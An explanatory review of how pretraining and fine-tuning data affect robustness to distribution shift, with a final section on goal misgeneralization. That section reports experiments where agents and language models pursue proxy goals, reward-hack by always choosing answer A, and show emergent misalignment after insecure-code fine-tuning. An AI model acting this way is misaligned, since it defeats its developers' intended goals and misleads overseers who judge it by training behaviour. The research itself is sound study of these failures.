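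Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on 7,650 shifts between US states. They wrote each census record as phrases of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model to convert the text into 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on these numbers for records from one state, and continued training it on 32 labelled records from another.

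Zeng and colleagues counted only the shifts in which the best method beat the runner-up by more than one point. Before the extra training, their method was best in 85% of these cases for predicting income, 78% for predicting who had moved house and 45% for predicting public insurance. After training on the 32 records, it was best in 86%, 86% and 56%. On the insurance task, the extra training raised performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs of states with the strongest concept shift. Even the version without extra training used 32 local labels to choose its settings, so all of these results depend on some local information.

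Which local examples developers collect also matters. In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues used a decision tree to find the people for whom the predictions of models trained on California and Puerto Rico data differed most, mainly college graduates in fields such as business and education. Adding 250 labelled records of these people to the training data helped more than adding 250 random records from Puerto Rico.

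The same analysis suggested that a column was missing from the data. Such jobs often depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mostly Spanish-speaking, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census database. With this column, the accuracy drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The column made no significant difference for South Dakota, so a feature that explains one shift may not explain another.

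A written description of the place could supply such information without anyone finding the right column. Zeng and colleagues added a Wikipedia text about each state's economy to the input. On the insurance task, with the extra training, this raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) by 1.4 points on average and by 1.7 on the 500 hardest pairs. The small network trains on a single state, so the description is the same in every training row, and the network can't learn what a different description implies until it trains on labels from another state.

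A large language model doesn't have this limitation in principle, because its pretraining text may already describe how work and income differ between California and Puerto Rico. Such text can help with concept shift, provided the user names the place. The evidence for this is weak so far. Zeng and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed both TabPFN and GPT-4o mini, which had 32 local examples in its prompt. But TabPFN received only 1,024 of the 20,000 available records from the original state, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so the comparison doesn't show what current language models can do.

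## Which shifts diverse data fixes and which it does not

Adding more census records doesn't help when the answer depends on a variable nobody recorded. More varied data could in principle help with most other shifts, but it has done so only in some cases. As a rule of thumb, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in that data. This rule fits most of the cases covered so far if we add that pretraining helps only when its data covers the new inputs well and the correct answer for a given input stays the same.

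### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

The rule starts from a theorem about logistic regression, which classifies an input x by a weighted sum w·x of its features. With labels y of +1 or −1, fine-tuning adjusts the weights w to minimize

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

summed over the fine-tuning examples. Suppose that these examples all lie in a subspace W of the space of possible inputs, as they do if one feature is always zero, and that L has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then turns the starting weights w₀ into

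ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀,

where w* lies in W and depends only on the fine-tuning data, and P⊥w₀ is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W.

The main idea of the proof is that the gradient of L is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights in a direction within W and never changes their component perpendicular to W. Within W, L has a single lowest point, w*, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

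For example, suppose a model has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two features. The first is the setting, +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The second is the glow of the animal's eyes in a flash photograph, +1 if it is typical of cats and −1 if it is typical of dogs. The fine-tuning photographs were all taken in daytime, so the glow feature is always 0. Half of them show cats, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors.

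An indoor animal is then a cat with probability 0.9, and the loss is lowest when the weight on the setting is ln 9, or about 2.2. Fine-tuning reaches that value from any starting point. The weight on the glow never affects the loss, so it keeps its starting value. The table shows how three starting values of the glow weight affect the prediction for a photograph of a cat outdoors at night, for which the setting is −1 and the glow is +1.

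| Starting weight on the glow | Final weights (setting, glow) | Probability the model gives "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (pretraining taught the right association) | 2.2, 3 | 69% |
| 0 (no pretraining) | 2.2, 0 | 10% |
| −3 (pretraining taught the wrong one) | 2.2, −3 | 0.5% |

A good starting point corrects the answer on night photographs and a bad one makes the error worse, but neither matters for daytime ones. If the proportions reverse when the models are used, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors, all three models classify 10% of daytime photographs correctly. Even a pretrained model that initially ignored the setting would end training with a weight of 2.2 on it.

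Harmful starting points also occur in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salman and colleagues, who pretrained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Unlike a network trained only on CIFAR-10, it was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

The theorem motivates the rule but doesn't prove it for real networks. It assumes that L has a minimum, which is false if the weights can separate the classes perfectly, and large networks often fit nearly all their training examples. It also concerns directions that are missing from the fine-tuning data, not unusual values. An input with a setting value of 10 would be unlike anything in the example's training data, yet according to the theorem, pretraining has no influence on how the model treats it. Finally, the theorem describes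 training that runs until it converges, and a model whose training stops early keeps part of its starting weights in every direction.

### Tests on altered and divided ImageNet data

To test the rule on neural networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four shifts by altering ImageNet photographs.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
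| Spurious tint (in-support) | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | close to zero |
| Label shift (in-support) | 500 of the classes supply 20% of the images | the same classes supply 80% | close to zero |
| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | unaltered | all have a random tint | substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | unaltered | upside down | substantial |

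The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and tested at successive stages of its training. It was compared with two fully fine-tuned pretrained transformers of the same size, one of them CLIP. Retraining the last layer first and then the rest of the network, a common way to protect pretrained features, made no difference on the in-support shifts.

The rule has limits. When 90% of the fine-tuning images had the tint of their class, instead of half, pretraining did give some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the shift was then close to out-of-support, because randomly tinted images were rare, and that a pretrained model extrapolates better from a few examples. Tu and colleagues similarly found that pretrained language models learn more from rare counterexamples. A CLIP model trained briefly or with very small steps also kept much of its robustness,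 even to the spurious tint, but was generally less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images.

Natural shifts mix both kinds of input, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three variants of ImageNet into an in-support and an out-of-support part. They trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from ImageNet or from the variant, and converted its answer into a ratio of probabilities:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)].

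An image counted as in-support if it was at least a fifth as likely to appear in ImageNet as in the variant (a ratio of at least 0.2).

| Variant | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of 55 pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very small on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | much higher on the out-of-support part |

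The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To account for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave more weight to out-of-support images that were about as hard as the in-support ones. They measured difficulty by how many models without pretraining got each image wrong. The advantage of pretraining shrank but remained large on the sketches and renditions. The in-support estimate for sketches is rough because there are only 162 images, so one model's accuracy has a standard error of up to 3.9 points.

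ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The classifier placed 81% of it out of support, yet none of the 55 models exceeded an effective robustness of 1.80%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that its images are harder than ImageNet's rather than unfamiliar. A classifier can also tell two collections apart by details irrelevant to recognizing the objects, so images that this test labels "out-of-support" don't always require a model to extrapolate.

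### Pretraining combined with de-biased data

If the rule is right, pretraining and methods for correcting bias should fix different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a model must work on later years and in every region. They compared a fine-tuned CLIP network with 100 networks of similar size trained from scratch on random subsets of the data. They also applied Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them gave the most. The two also corrected errors on largely different images.

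Part of the gain from reweighting may come from newer data rather than from balance, because the researchers retrained the last layer on the benchmark's validation images, which date from after the training years. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, newer labelled images alone had considerably raised accuracy in the worst region.

On a version of CIFAR-10 with both a spurious tint and an unfamiliar black border, combining the two remedies gave the highest accuracy on shifted data, but not the highest effective robustness. The remedies overlapped more there, probably because classifying each test image correctly required handling both the tint and the border.

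The result with the clearest practical use comes from CelebA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a second version of each, changing the hair from blond to not blond or the reverse. The editing model also tended to change skin tone and eye colour, so they kept only its edits to the hair. In the resulting 64 pictures, hair colour is almost the only difference between the classes. A CLIP model fine-tuned on them had high accuracy and high effective robustness for the worst group. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, about 160,000 photographs, had very little effective robustness.

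The 64 edited pictures included no men, but the fine-tuned model worked on men too. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures also avoided the shortcut, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples, and carried over less well from women to men. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, with equal numbers in each class, also worked, though somewhat less well.

The researchers could tune more carefully than a developer with only 64 pictures, because they chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of that size from a pool of 16,000 pictures. Still, the test shows that the composition of the fine-tuning data can matter far more than its size, provided that pretraining has already supplied the variety.

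### The rule against the cases

The table compares each case with the rule and the two additions. The entries are judgements, since no study has measured coverage the same way across all the cases. A dash marks models that people use zero-shot or without fine-tuning for the task.

| Case | Inputs new to the fine-tuning data? | Well covered in pretraining? | Shortcut in the fine-tuning data? | Does p(y\|x) change? | What broad pretraining achieved |
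|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches and other renditions | Yes | Yes | No | No | Large gains |
| ImageNet-V2 | Hardly | Yes | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Objects in poor homes | Yes | No | Not mainly | Partly, through the labels | Higher accuracy, large gap |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | No | Yes | Yes | No | Little without balanced data |
| Animals on unusual backgrounds, CLIP zero-shot | – | Yes | – (in the pretraining data) | No | Smaller gap with larger models and cleaner data |
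| Subgroups missing from training | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No | Gains in some cases |
| Slides from new hospitals | Yes | Partly | If hospital and diagnosis correlate | Mostly no | Better tumour detection, hospital still visible |
| Satellite images, later years and Africa | Yes | Poorly | Unclear | Partly, for wealth | Higher accuracy, large regional gap |
| Material from after the cutoff | Yes | No | Not mainly | For changed facts | Little protection |
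| Low-resource languages | – | No | – | Mostly no | Gap closing where text exists |
| Dialects | – | Partly | – | No | More errors, some prejudice |
| Census and bank records | Some | Little | Sometimes | Often | No sign of extra robustness |

Sketches and Dollar Street show that a developer can't predict whether pretraining will help just from knowing that the inputs are new. A pencil drawing of a dog and a photograph of a charcoal stove are both unlike typical ImageNet photographs. But the web contains a vast number of drawings of dogs with captions that name them, and far fewer photographs of charcoal stoves in low-income kitchens. In terms of the theorem, both inputs lie in a direction that the fine-tuning data don't constrain, but pretraining has given the model a useful starting weight only for the drawing.

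Pretraining fails to fix concept shift for a different reason. In the theorem, w* is the best solution for the place that supplied the fine-tuning data. If the correct answers differ elsewhere, w* is wrong there, whatever the starting point. Text from after a model's cutoff can't be in the pretraining data, however broad the collection. In a 2021 survey cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues had already listed extrapolation across time and spurious correlations among the failures that pretraining was unlikely to address.

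The rule also assumes that a model is fully fine-tuned. A zero-shot model has only the shortcuts it learned in pretraining, such as CLIP's reliance on snow for polar bears. Averaging it with a fine-tuned version can therefore help against bias in the fine-tuning data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that averaging is most valuable for this purpose.

### How well pretraining has to cover a concept

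"Covered by the pretraining data" is a matter of degree. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked what predicts the accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model on a kind of image absent from its fine-tuning data. For instance, the model might learn from sketches and product photographs and then classify pictures from wildlife cameras. One candidate was how closely a test image resembles its nearest match among 400 million web images. The other was the alignment score,

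cos(f(I), g(T)),

the similarity between CLIP's features for the image I and for its correct label T, measured before fine-tuning.

Resemblance to a pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly, but alignment predicted it strongly. Accuracy was almost zero for some low-alignment images and close to perfect for high-alignment ones. Teterwak and colleagues then divided five standard datasets by alignment. Every fine-tuning method they tested did poorly on the low-alignment part, where a recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. On the high-alignment part, some methods beat a model trained on the target images.

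This supports the theorem's implication that a model's starting point determines how it handles unfamiliar inputs. But CLIP also uses the alignment score to classify images zero-shot, so the finding partly restates that fine-tuning rarely corrects the pretrained model's large errors. Wrong labels and unclear photographs also lower the score, and they make an image hard for any method to classify.

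Earlier evidence suggested that accuracy on new kinds of images comes mostly from the pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that in some settings this accuracy rose as the researchers froze more of the pretrained layers. Retraining only the last layer beat full fine-tuning when the test images resembled the pretraining data. The paper warns that tests that start from pretrained weights may measure leakage from the pretraining data rather than generalization, and it recommends training from scratch when comparing methods.

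In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues studied how much data models need for a rare concept. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly names of objects, and counted how often each appeared in five web collections. An image-caption pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models and the rest image generators.

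In every comparison, performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f.

If ten times as many examples of a concept raise accuracy on it by 10 points, a gain of 20 points takes 100 times as many. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend in models trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, and in models trained on 30 million synthetic image–text pairs. Removing the similar images sharply reduced accuracy, so accuracy depends on resemblance to the test images as well as on frequency.

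The formula implies that more data with the same mix raises accuracy without narrowing the gaps between groups, until accuracy on the common groups nears its ceiling. Suppose the web has 100,000 images of one kind of stove and 100 of another. If b is 10 points, accuracy on the two differs by 30 points. A collection ten times as large, with the same mix, raises both by 10 points and leaves the difference at 30. That would explain why better models raised accuracy on Dollar Street and in Africa on FMoW without closing the absolute gap, although neither study tested this explanation.

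Collecting data from a different source doesn't necessarily change the mix either. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 across four of the collections, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. In each collection, over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common, which made those pairs of little use for learning a concept.

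Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. However, among the larger models, a one-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of 1.58 points on the rare concepts, compared with 0.53 points on Dollar Street. The two figures come from different sets of models, but the comparison suggests that scale helps more with rare things that have distinctive names and clear photographs than with objects that have familiar names but look unfamiliar.

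The logarithmic trend compares different concepts, so it doesn't prove that adding examples of one concept would raise its accuracy by the predicted amount. Rare concepts may be inherently harder to recognize. A wormsnake, for example, has many look-alikes. The tagging model that counted the images may have missed rare concepts more often than common ones. The trend also comes from collections with the web's natural mix of concepts, so it may not hold when a developer adds photographs of only one kind of stove.

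### More data or better data

*The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning* reports that pretraining on LAION, a large web collection, took 2,000 times as much data to match pretraining on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The choice of source mattered most when developers had few labelled examples of the new task, and less as they added more. Careful labels can therefore make up for a much smaller dataset when the new task resembles ImageNet.

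However, which data is better depends on the shift. Strict quality filtering helped CLIP on CounterAnimal, but the English-only filter hurt it on objects from poor homes, and filtering by CLIP's own ratings seemed to favour older image-text pairs. Developers who judge data by ImageNet accuracy will tend to overlook these drawbacks.

### Evidence that pretraining also helps against shortcuts

The most direct challenge to the rule comes from an earlier and larger study, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021). Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, four of them synthetic. In each dataset they created three shifts: a spurious correlation, an attribute value with few training examples, and one with none.

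| Shift | How ImageNet pretraining did | Strongest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | consistent gains, but not the best | CycleGAN, which generates training images with the attribute changed |
| Few examples of an attribute value | consistently the best | CycleGAN and ordinary image distortions helped somewhat |
| No examples of it | among the best overall, but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam | distortions or DANN on tissue slides, other network types on wildlife photographs |

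The bottom row broadly fits the rule once the first addition is included. ImageNet has little in common with images of stained tissue, so pretraining on it did not help the model extrapolate to a new hospital. The top row seems to contradict the rule, because pretraining helped even though the problem was a bias in the training data.

Much of this conflict comes from how the studies measure success. Wiles and colleagues report the change in accuracy relative to a network without pretraining, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure effective robustness, which subtracts the gain expected from higher ordinary accuracy. A pretrained model can be more accurate on every group and still rely on the shortcut just as much. The training sets of Wiles and colleagues also contained some examples that broke the correlation, which pretrained models learn well from, and they oversampled rare combinations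 when training their standard networks. The remaining disagreement is therefore small, but the rule doesn't mean that pretraining is useless for the worst group.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch on seven datasets. The pretrained models were generally more accurate overall and did better on the worst group, but their gaps between subgroups were not consistently smaller. For a hospital or a bank, higher worst-group accuracy may matter more than a smaller gap.

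*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also supports the rule. It fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA after pretraining it on ImageNet, where the shortcut between gender and hair colour hardly exists. Pretraining helped, but the network still had less effective robustness than a generative classifier trained from scratch. A generative classifier learns what whole images of each class look like and picks the class that makes a new image most probable, so it can't rely on a single convenient cue. The comparison was preliminary, but the pretrained network had the advantage of learning from 1.2 million more labelled images.

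A biased final layer can also make pretrained features look less robust than they are. Shi et al. (2022), in *How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?*, noted that the last layer picks up spurious correlations, so they trained it on shifted data before judging the features. Measured this way, models pretrained without labels were consistently more robust than those pretrained with labels. This agrees with the results on Waterbirds and Dollar Street, where the features contained useful information that the original last layer did not use.

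Balancing the fine-tuning data doesn't always matter, though. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) links the effect of balancing to how separated the subgroups are in a model's features. Developers could use this to decide which subgroups are worth collecting extra examples for.

Fine-tuning can introduce shortcuts into language models in the same way. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks in which a spurious cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the data. They compared training on example answers with two methods that use people's preferences between answers or their ratings of them. Models often, but not always, did worse when the cue appeared in 90% of the data. The preference and rating methods held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning, but no method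 was best on every task. Pretraining on broad text therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from biased fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning on varied data can reduce errors from misleading cues that varied pretraining did not prevent. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two multimodal language models on questions that covered many misleading cues, then tested them on cues absent from the training questions. Both models improved, and they improved further with synthetic examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary images instead helped one model slightly and made the other slightly worse. However, the models fine-tuned on misleading cues became less accurate on images without such cues. Mixing ordinary images into the training set recovered much of that accuracy but lost some of the improvement on the misleading images.

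## What this implies for the goals of advanced AI systems

When fine-tuning data fit both the intended feature and a shortcut, a classifier can learn to rely on the shortcut. For the same reason, an agent that acts over many steps may learn to pursue a proxy, a goal that led to the same behaviour as the intended one throughout training. Researchers have shown this in small game-playing agents, and experiments from 2026 show something similar in language models. Whether it will happen in much more capable systems depends mainly on how strongly pretraining already favours the intended goal, and on whether later training includes situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

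### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often past the coin.

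This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random, and from goal misspecification, in which the training signal itself is wrong. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every training level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of misspecification, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at producing correct answers.

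In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. Agents that reached it carried on through it in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes their behaviour better than "go to the wall". The number of coins collected is a poor guide to what an agent has learned, because agents can hit coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

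To separate a wrong goal from incompetence formally, Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent or a "device" that pursues nothing better explains a path τ. The probability of the path under the first hypothesis is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where R runs over possible goals and η(R) is the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device. In a small grid world, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, and lower is better. For an agent that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds, and choosing a sensible prior over goals is difficult.

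*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned an unintended goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed each time. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points with every mistake, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competently pursuing the wrong goal was worse than being incompetent.

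### From robustness failures to goals

The argument from these cases to advanced AI systems has four steps, which differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training behaviour can fit several goals | Direct, from classifiers and game-playing agents, and a formal result |
| Pretraining makes a system competent in more new situations | Direct, from image and language models |
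| Pretraining doesn't remove a proxy that matches the intended goal throughout later training | Mixed, from classifiers and small language models; an analogy for the goals of advanced systems |
| A more capable system then pursues the proxy more effectively | Small agents show competent pursuit of a proxy; the rest is an analogy |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both lead to the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. Training may then produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in other situations. For example, if a system learns from an engineer's labels and all of them are correct, "predict the correct label" and "predict the label the engineer would give" are equally good policies in training. They differ only where the engineer would be wrong. The result shows that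 training can produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn or gets feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but left them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. That comparison is an analogy too, and we can infer little from it about how a pretrained network would learn.

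*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes incompetent behaviour from competent pursuit of the wrong outcomes. Suppose an agent plans with one model that predicts what will happen and another that rates the outcomes. A better predictive model reduces incompetent behaviour, but if the ratings are biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes. Ordinary improvements in generalization may then be useless or harmful.

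The claim that pretraining leaves the proxy in place is the weakest part of the argument. It doesn't follow from the theorem on logistic regression, which shows that fine-tuning erases the influence of the starting weights in every direction that the fine-tuning data cover, because a perfect proxy leaves one direction uncovered. Suppose one feature represents the intended goal and another the proxy, and they agree in every fine-tuning example, so that each input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Every training step then changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays where pretraining left it. When the features disagree, as in (1, −1), the model's score is exactly that difference, so pretraining alone decides which feature determines the prediction.

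The result changes if the proxy feature is more prominent. If it takes the values 2 and −2, each step moves the weights in the direction (1, 2). A model that starts with weights (0, 0) favours the proxy from the first step. A model that starts with (3, 0) favours the intended feature until its weights reach (4, 2), where its score on the conflicting input (1, −2) is 4 − 4 = 0. Reaching that point takes a long time because the model already assigns 95% probability to the right answer on every training example, so each update is small.

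In this simplified model, a strong initial preference for the intended goal can survive a normal amount of training, but a weak one can't. The results on classifiers are compatible with this. A network pretrained on ImageNet learns about both birds and landscapes, without a clear preference between them, which fits the failure of Kirichenko and colleagues' network on the version of Waterbirds where every training image shows the bird on its usual background.

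### Tests on language models

In an early example, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it further. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model requested the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluated it. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", Gopher responded "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. The examples were consistent with both requesting only the values needed and always asking a question before answering.

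Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a closer equivalent of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning, with the correct answer always in position A. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% after the same training with shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to A.

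Some of the models that failed could still do part of the mathematics, but they followed the proxy when choosing an answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. According to a language model that graded the reasoning, this model reached the right solution but chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions, compared with 6% after shuffled training. The 66% figure fell to 19% under a stricter check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

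The training schedule probably made the shortcut more attractive. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second they answered before writing their reasoning. Under those conditions, a small model that can't solve a problem without working through it gains a lot from choosing A. The experiments covered only this one, extreme proxy, so the results don't show how models respond to subtler ones.

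Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied how training chooses between policies that look the same in training. They first fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate a mixture of several policies, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. In their idealized model, policy i has a share w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j) of the mixture and an average reward r_i in training. Gradient ascent then changes η_i at the rate

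w_i (r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum die out. Among those that tie for the maximum, the one with the largest initial share gains ground on the others.

One test of temporal drift labelled every question with a year from 2024 to 2027. The fine-tuning data mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. Their shares of the data were 80%, 15% and 5%. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. The 2026 policy would have earned just as much reward, but it had started with a smaller share. Training on questions labelled 2026 then raised the model's use of the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was 0% throughout.

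The 0% is not very informative, because the researchers had built in no policy that answered questions from 2027. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select among existing policies without creating a new one, but it does not show that real models contain such policies. A second result is harder to dismiss. The model had two policies and was given identical questions under two labels, A and B. Training on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to zero. The model could have answered the questions labelled B equally well, but training had selected a policy that refused them. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately simple and artificial.

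Other work tests whether ordinary safety training removes misbehaviour caused by narrow training. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples were themselves bad, so this isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, but it does show how far the effects of corrective data extend. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat examples. On ordinary questions, the model misbehaved in less than 0.4% of its answers, even when 90% of the data were insecure code. When a prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

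Chat training after the insecure code training worked much better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, and it misbehaved in 0.41% of answers with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that this is ten times the rate without the prompt, but it is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). The mixing experiment is strong evidence that a model can behave well on standard tests and badly in contexts like those of its bad training data, but there is only weak evidence that the problem lasts after sequential training.

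### The objection that classifiers have no goals

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reference to inner desires, so their definition can apply even to a network that labels birds. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and a model as capable of a task if it can learn it quickly with a little tuning. A Waterbirds network fits the definition because its behaviour is partly consistent with classifying backgrounds, while retraining its last layer quickly recovers its ability to classify birds. The network doesn't want anything, though, so its mistakes may reveal little about what an advanced agent would want.

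That shows how broad the definition is. A classifier that mislabels a gull makes one mistake, but an agent can keep making its situation worse, as the one that followed the wrong partner did. Classifiers therefore provide evidence about which features training selects, but not about whether a system will plan and act to achieve a proxy.

The two sides expect different failures. If advanced systems have no stable goals outside training, their errors should be scattered and hard to summarize. If they do have goals, their behaviour in many unfamiliar situations should fit one alternative aim. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on small agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some on one target and some on two in sequence, and then gave them pairs of objects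 to choose between in 276 new kinds of environment. They assigned each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between A and B as

P(A over B) = σ(score_A − score_B),

where σ is the logistic function. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the others. The agents' choices outside training were therefore mostly coherent, though nothing in the training required this. These agents had only ever learned to walk to objects, so a preference among objects is a modest kind of goal.

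Other results favour the sceptics. In CoinRun, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, but the agent ran through the wall when it could. The two had learned different proxies, so no single part of the system contained "the agent's goal". In the language-model experiment by Mishra and colleagues, "always choose A" looks more like a habit than a goal. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to choose between a career of killing people for money and honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B.

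### Preferences from pretraining and small corrections

A second objection is that pretrained models already represent what people want, because so much of their pretraining text is about it. If so, fine-tuning only has to point a model towards a goal it already understands, and a small amount of unbiased data may be enough. Results on classifiers support this. A few hundred balanced examples were enough to retrain the last layer on Waterbirds, and 64 were enough to fine-tune CLIP on CelebA. Similarly, in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, even without pretraining.

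This view predicts that models with better pretraining will resist a perfect proxy, and that brief corrective training will repair behaviour in every context. The opposing view predicts that the proxy will persist in contexts the corrective data don't cover. Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence for each. The larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut, as the first view predicts, possibly because they already solved most of the problems and had little to gain from it. But Llama 3.1-8B, which also did well with shuffled answers, collapsed. Even the largest model they tested is small by current standards.

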